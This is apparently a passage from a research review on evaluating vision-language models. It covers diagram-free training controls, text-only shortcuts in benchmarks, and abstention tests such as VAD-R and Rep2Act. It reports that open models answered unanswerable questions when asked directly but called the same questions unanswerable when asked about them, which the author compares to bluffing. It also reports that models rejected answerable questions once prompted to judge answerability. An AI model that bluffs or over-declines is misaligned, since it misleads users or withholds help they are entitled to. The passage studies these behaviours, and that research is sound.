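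Removing the picture when testing a model isn't enough to show that it learned from pictures. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, replacing every diagram with a grey rectangle in some runs. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the original model, in percentage points:

| | Tested with diagrams | Tested with grey rectangles |
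| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with diagrams | +23.8 | +1.9 |
| Trained with grey rectangles | +12.5 | +1.4 |

A model trained without diagrams still made about half the gain of one trained with them. In a 7B model, the share was nearly four-fifths. Both gains almost disappear when the models are tested without diagrams, but that result alone doesn't show that training taught them to use diagrams. The training may have improved how the models reason about geometry, which they could then apply to what they already saw. Testing whether training improves a model's use of images therefore requires a comparison model trained without images, as well as a test without them.

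The same training can even make a model worse at locating things. In two longer runs with real diagrams, geometry accuracy rose from 17.5 to about 44 per cent, but the model's score for finding a named point on a plot and reading its position fell from 45.5 to about 41.

Ye and colleagues then designed a task that a model can't solve without looking, such as giving the x-coordinate of the lowest point on a plot. Each question comes with two plots that are identical except for one change, such as a moved point, that alters the right answer. Training a 7B model on plots with 8 or 12 points raised its accuracy on plots with 20 points from 42.5 to 74.0 per cent after 30 steps, and to 87.5 per cent after 100. A model trained on grey rectangles gained essentially nothing after 30 steps. When the researchers trained with a caption that gave away the answer, the gain shrank by nearly two-thirds.

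Reading coordinates is very different from describing an aeroplane, but Ye and colleagues' design reveals a weakness in FINER-Tuning. They changed the picture and kept the question the same. FINER-Tuning changes the question instead, so a model could learn to recognise the kind of phrase that Phi-4 writes when it alters a detail, without checking the picture. Training a version without images would show how much this matters, but Xiao and colleagues don't report one.

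A model can score well using such clues alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models, which were given the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. FINER may contain fewer such clues, but it would take an experiment to show that.

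Swapping the image for a wrong one is a harder test than removing it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) pairs each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trains the model to answer only when shown the right image. After training, the model no longer invented answers about blank images. Its remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the same kind, and it also declined some questions about the right image. Checking that an image is plausible is evidently easier than checking that it supports the answer.

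### Saying that it can't tell

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) says an honest model should answer when the image settles the question, and decline when information is missing or several answers are equally defensible. A test of this needs both kinds of question, because a model that always declined would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions alone. MM-UPD, as *Dr. No* (2026) describes it, pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version and gives credit only if the model answers the first and declines the second.

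Even a paired test can be easy to pass without looking at the images. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, trained a classifier on a model's internal state after the model had read only the text of MM-UPD's questions. The classifier identified the unanswerable ones with 90 per cent accuracy. They then built their own test, VAD-R, from ordinary photographs and removed questions whose wording gave the answer away, which reduced the same kind of classifier's accuracy to chance. Most of VAD-R's unanswerable questions concern something too small, blurred or hidden to make out, like the paint on the distant aeroplane.

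Eight open models and three commercial ones took the test in two ways. They either answered each question directly, or judged whether the image contained enough information to answer it:

| | Open models | Commercial models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined an unanswerable question when answering directly | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| Called an unanswerable question unanswerable when asked | 78.0% | 94.9% |
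| Called an answerable question unanswerable when asked | 22.8% | 31.6% |

The last row shows that some of the improvement is caution, because asking also made the models reject many questions they could have answered. But they rejected far more of the unanswerable ones, so they had some information about which questions were answerable. He and Chen found that information in the internal state of two Qwen2.5-VL models before they began a direct answer. A score based on the 3B model's state would correctly rank a pair of questions, one answerable and one unanswerable, about 90 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that models invent some details because they fail to use information they already have about whether a question is answerable.

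He and Chen's training method, Rep2Act, makes the model write a marker for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before anything else. The share of VAD-R questions that the 3B model correctly chose to answer or decline rose from 56.7 to 86.3 per cent, though part of this gain comes from practice, because some of the training data came from VAD-R. On TUBench, which uses different material such as tables and geometry, the tuned model's F1 for unanswerable questions was 53.3 per cent, slightly better than GPT-4o's. But about half of TUBench's questions are unanswerable, so a model that always declined would score about 66 per cent. The tendency to decline seems to transfer to new material better than the ability to judge when to decline.

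This judgement was also poor in other tests. In *MoHoBench* (2025), most of the 28 models failed to respond honestly to unanswerable questions about images, although some of the questions were philosophical and had little to do with vision. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on hidden or misleading spatial arrangements and reports that none exceeded 55 per cent in both precision and recall for declining to answer.

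None of these tests gives credit for a coarser answer, such as "a pale aeroplane". KnowAda trains models to write "vehicles" instead of "three limousines", but that passes the test only if the model still writes "three limousines" when it can count them. A direct test would show the model the same object at several distances and check whether its description became less precise as the object looked smaller.

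### Standing by its own details

He and Chen's results also come closest to testing whether models stand by what they write. On at least two-thirds of the unanswerable questions, the open models gave an answer when asked directly but judged the question unanswerable when asked whether it could be answered. We would probably say that a person who did this was bluffing.

The equivalent for captions would be to split a model's description into single details and ask the model about each one in a fresh conversation. The questions would have to include false alternatives, because a model that tends to say yes would confirm both that the aeroplane is white and that it is green. Comparing the results before and after training would show whether the model had become more likely to confirm what it wrote and reject the alternatives.

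A model can also repeat a wrong detail consistently. If it misreads dark blue as black, it will probably answer "black" every time, which is inaccurate but not dishonest. Answers based on expectation can be just as consistent. Zheng and colleagues found that LLaVA and similar models often invented the same object in reply to different requests. Repeating the question with the aeroplane blurred out would help to distinguish misreading from expectation. If the model still called the aeroplane white, without any sign of doubt, it would be relying on something other than the paint.
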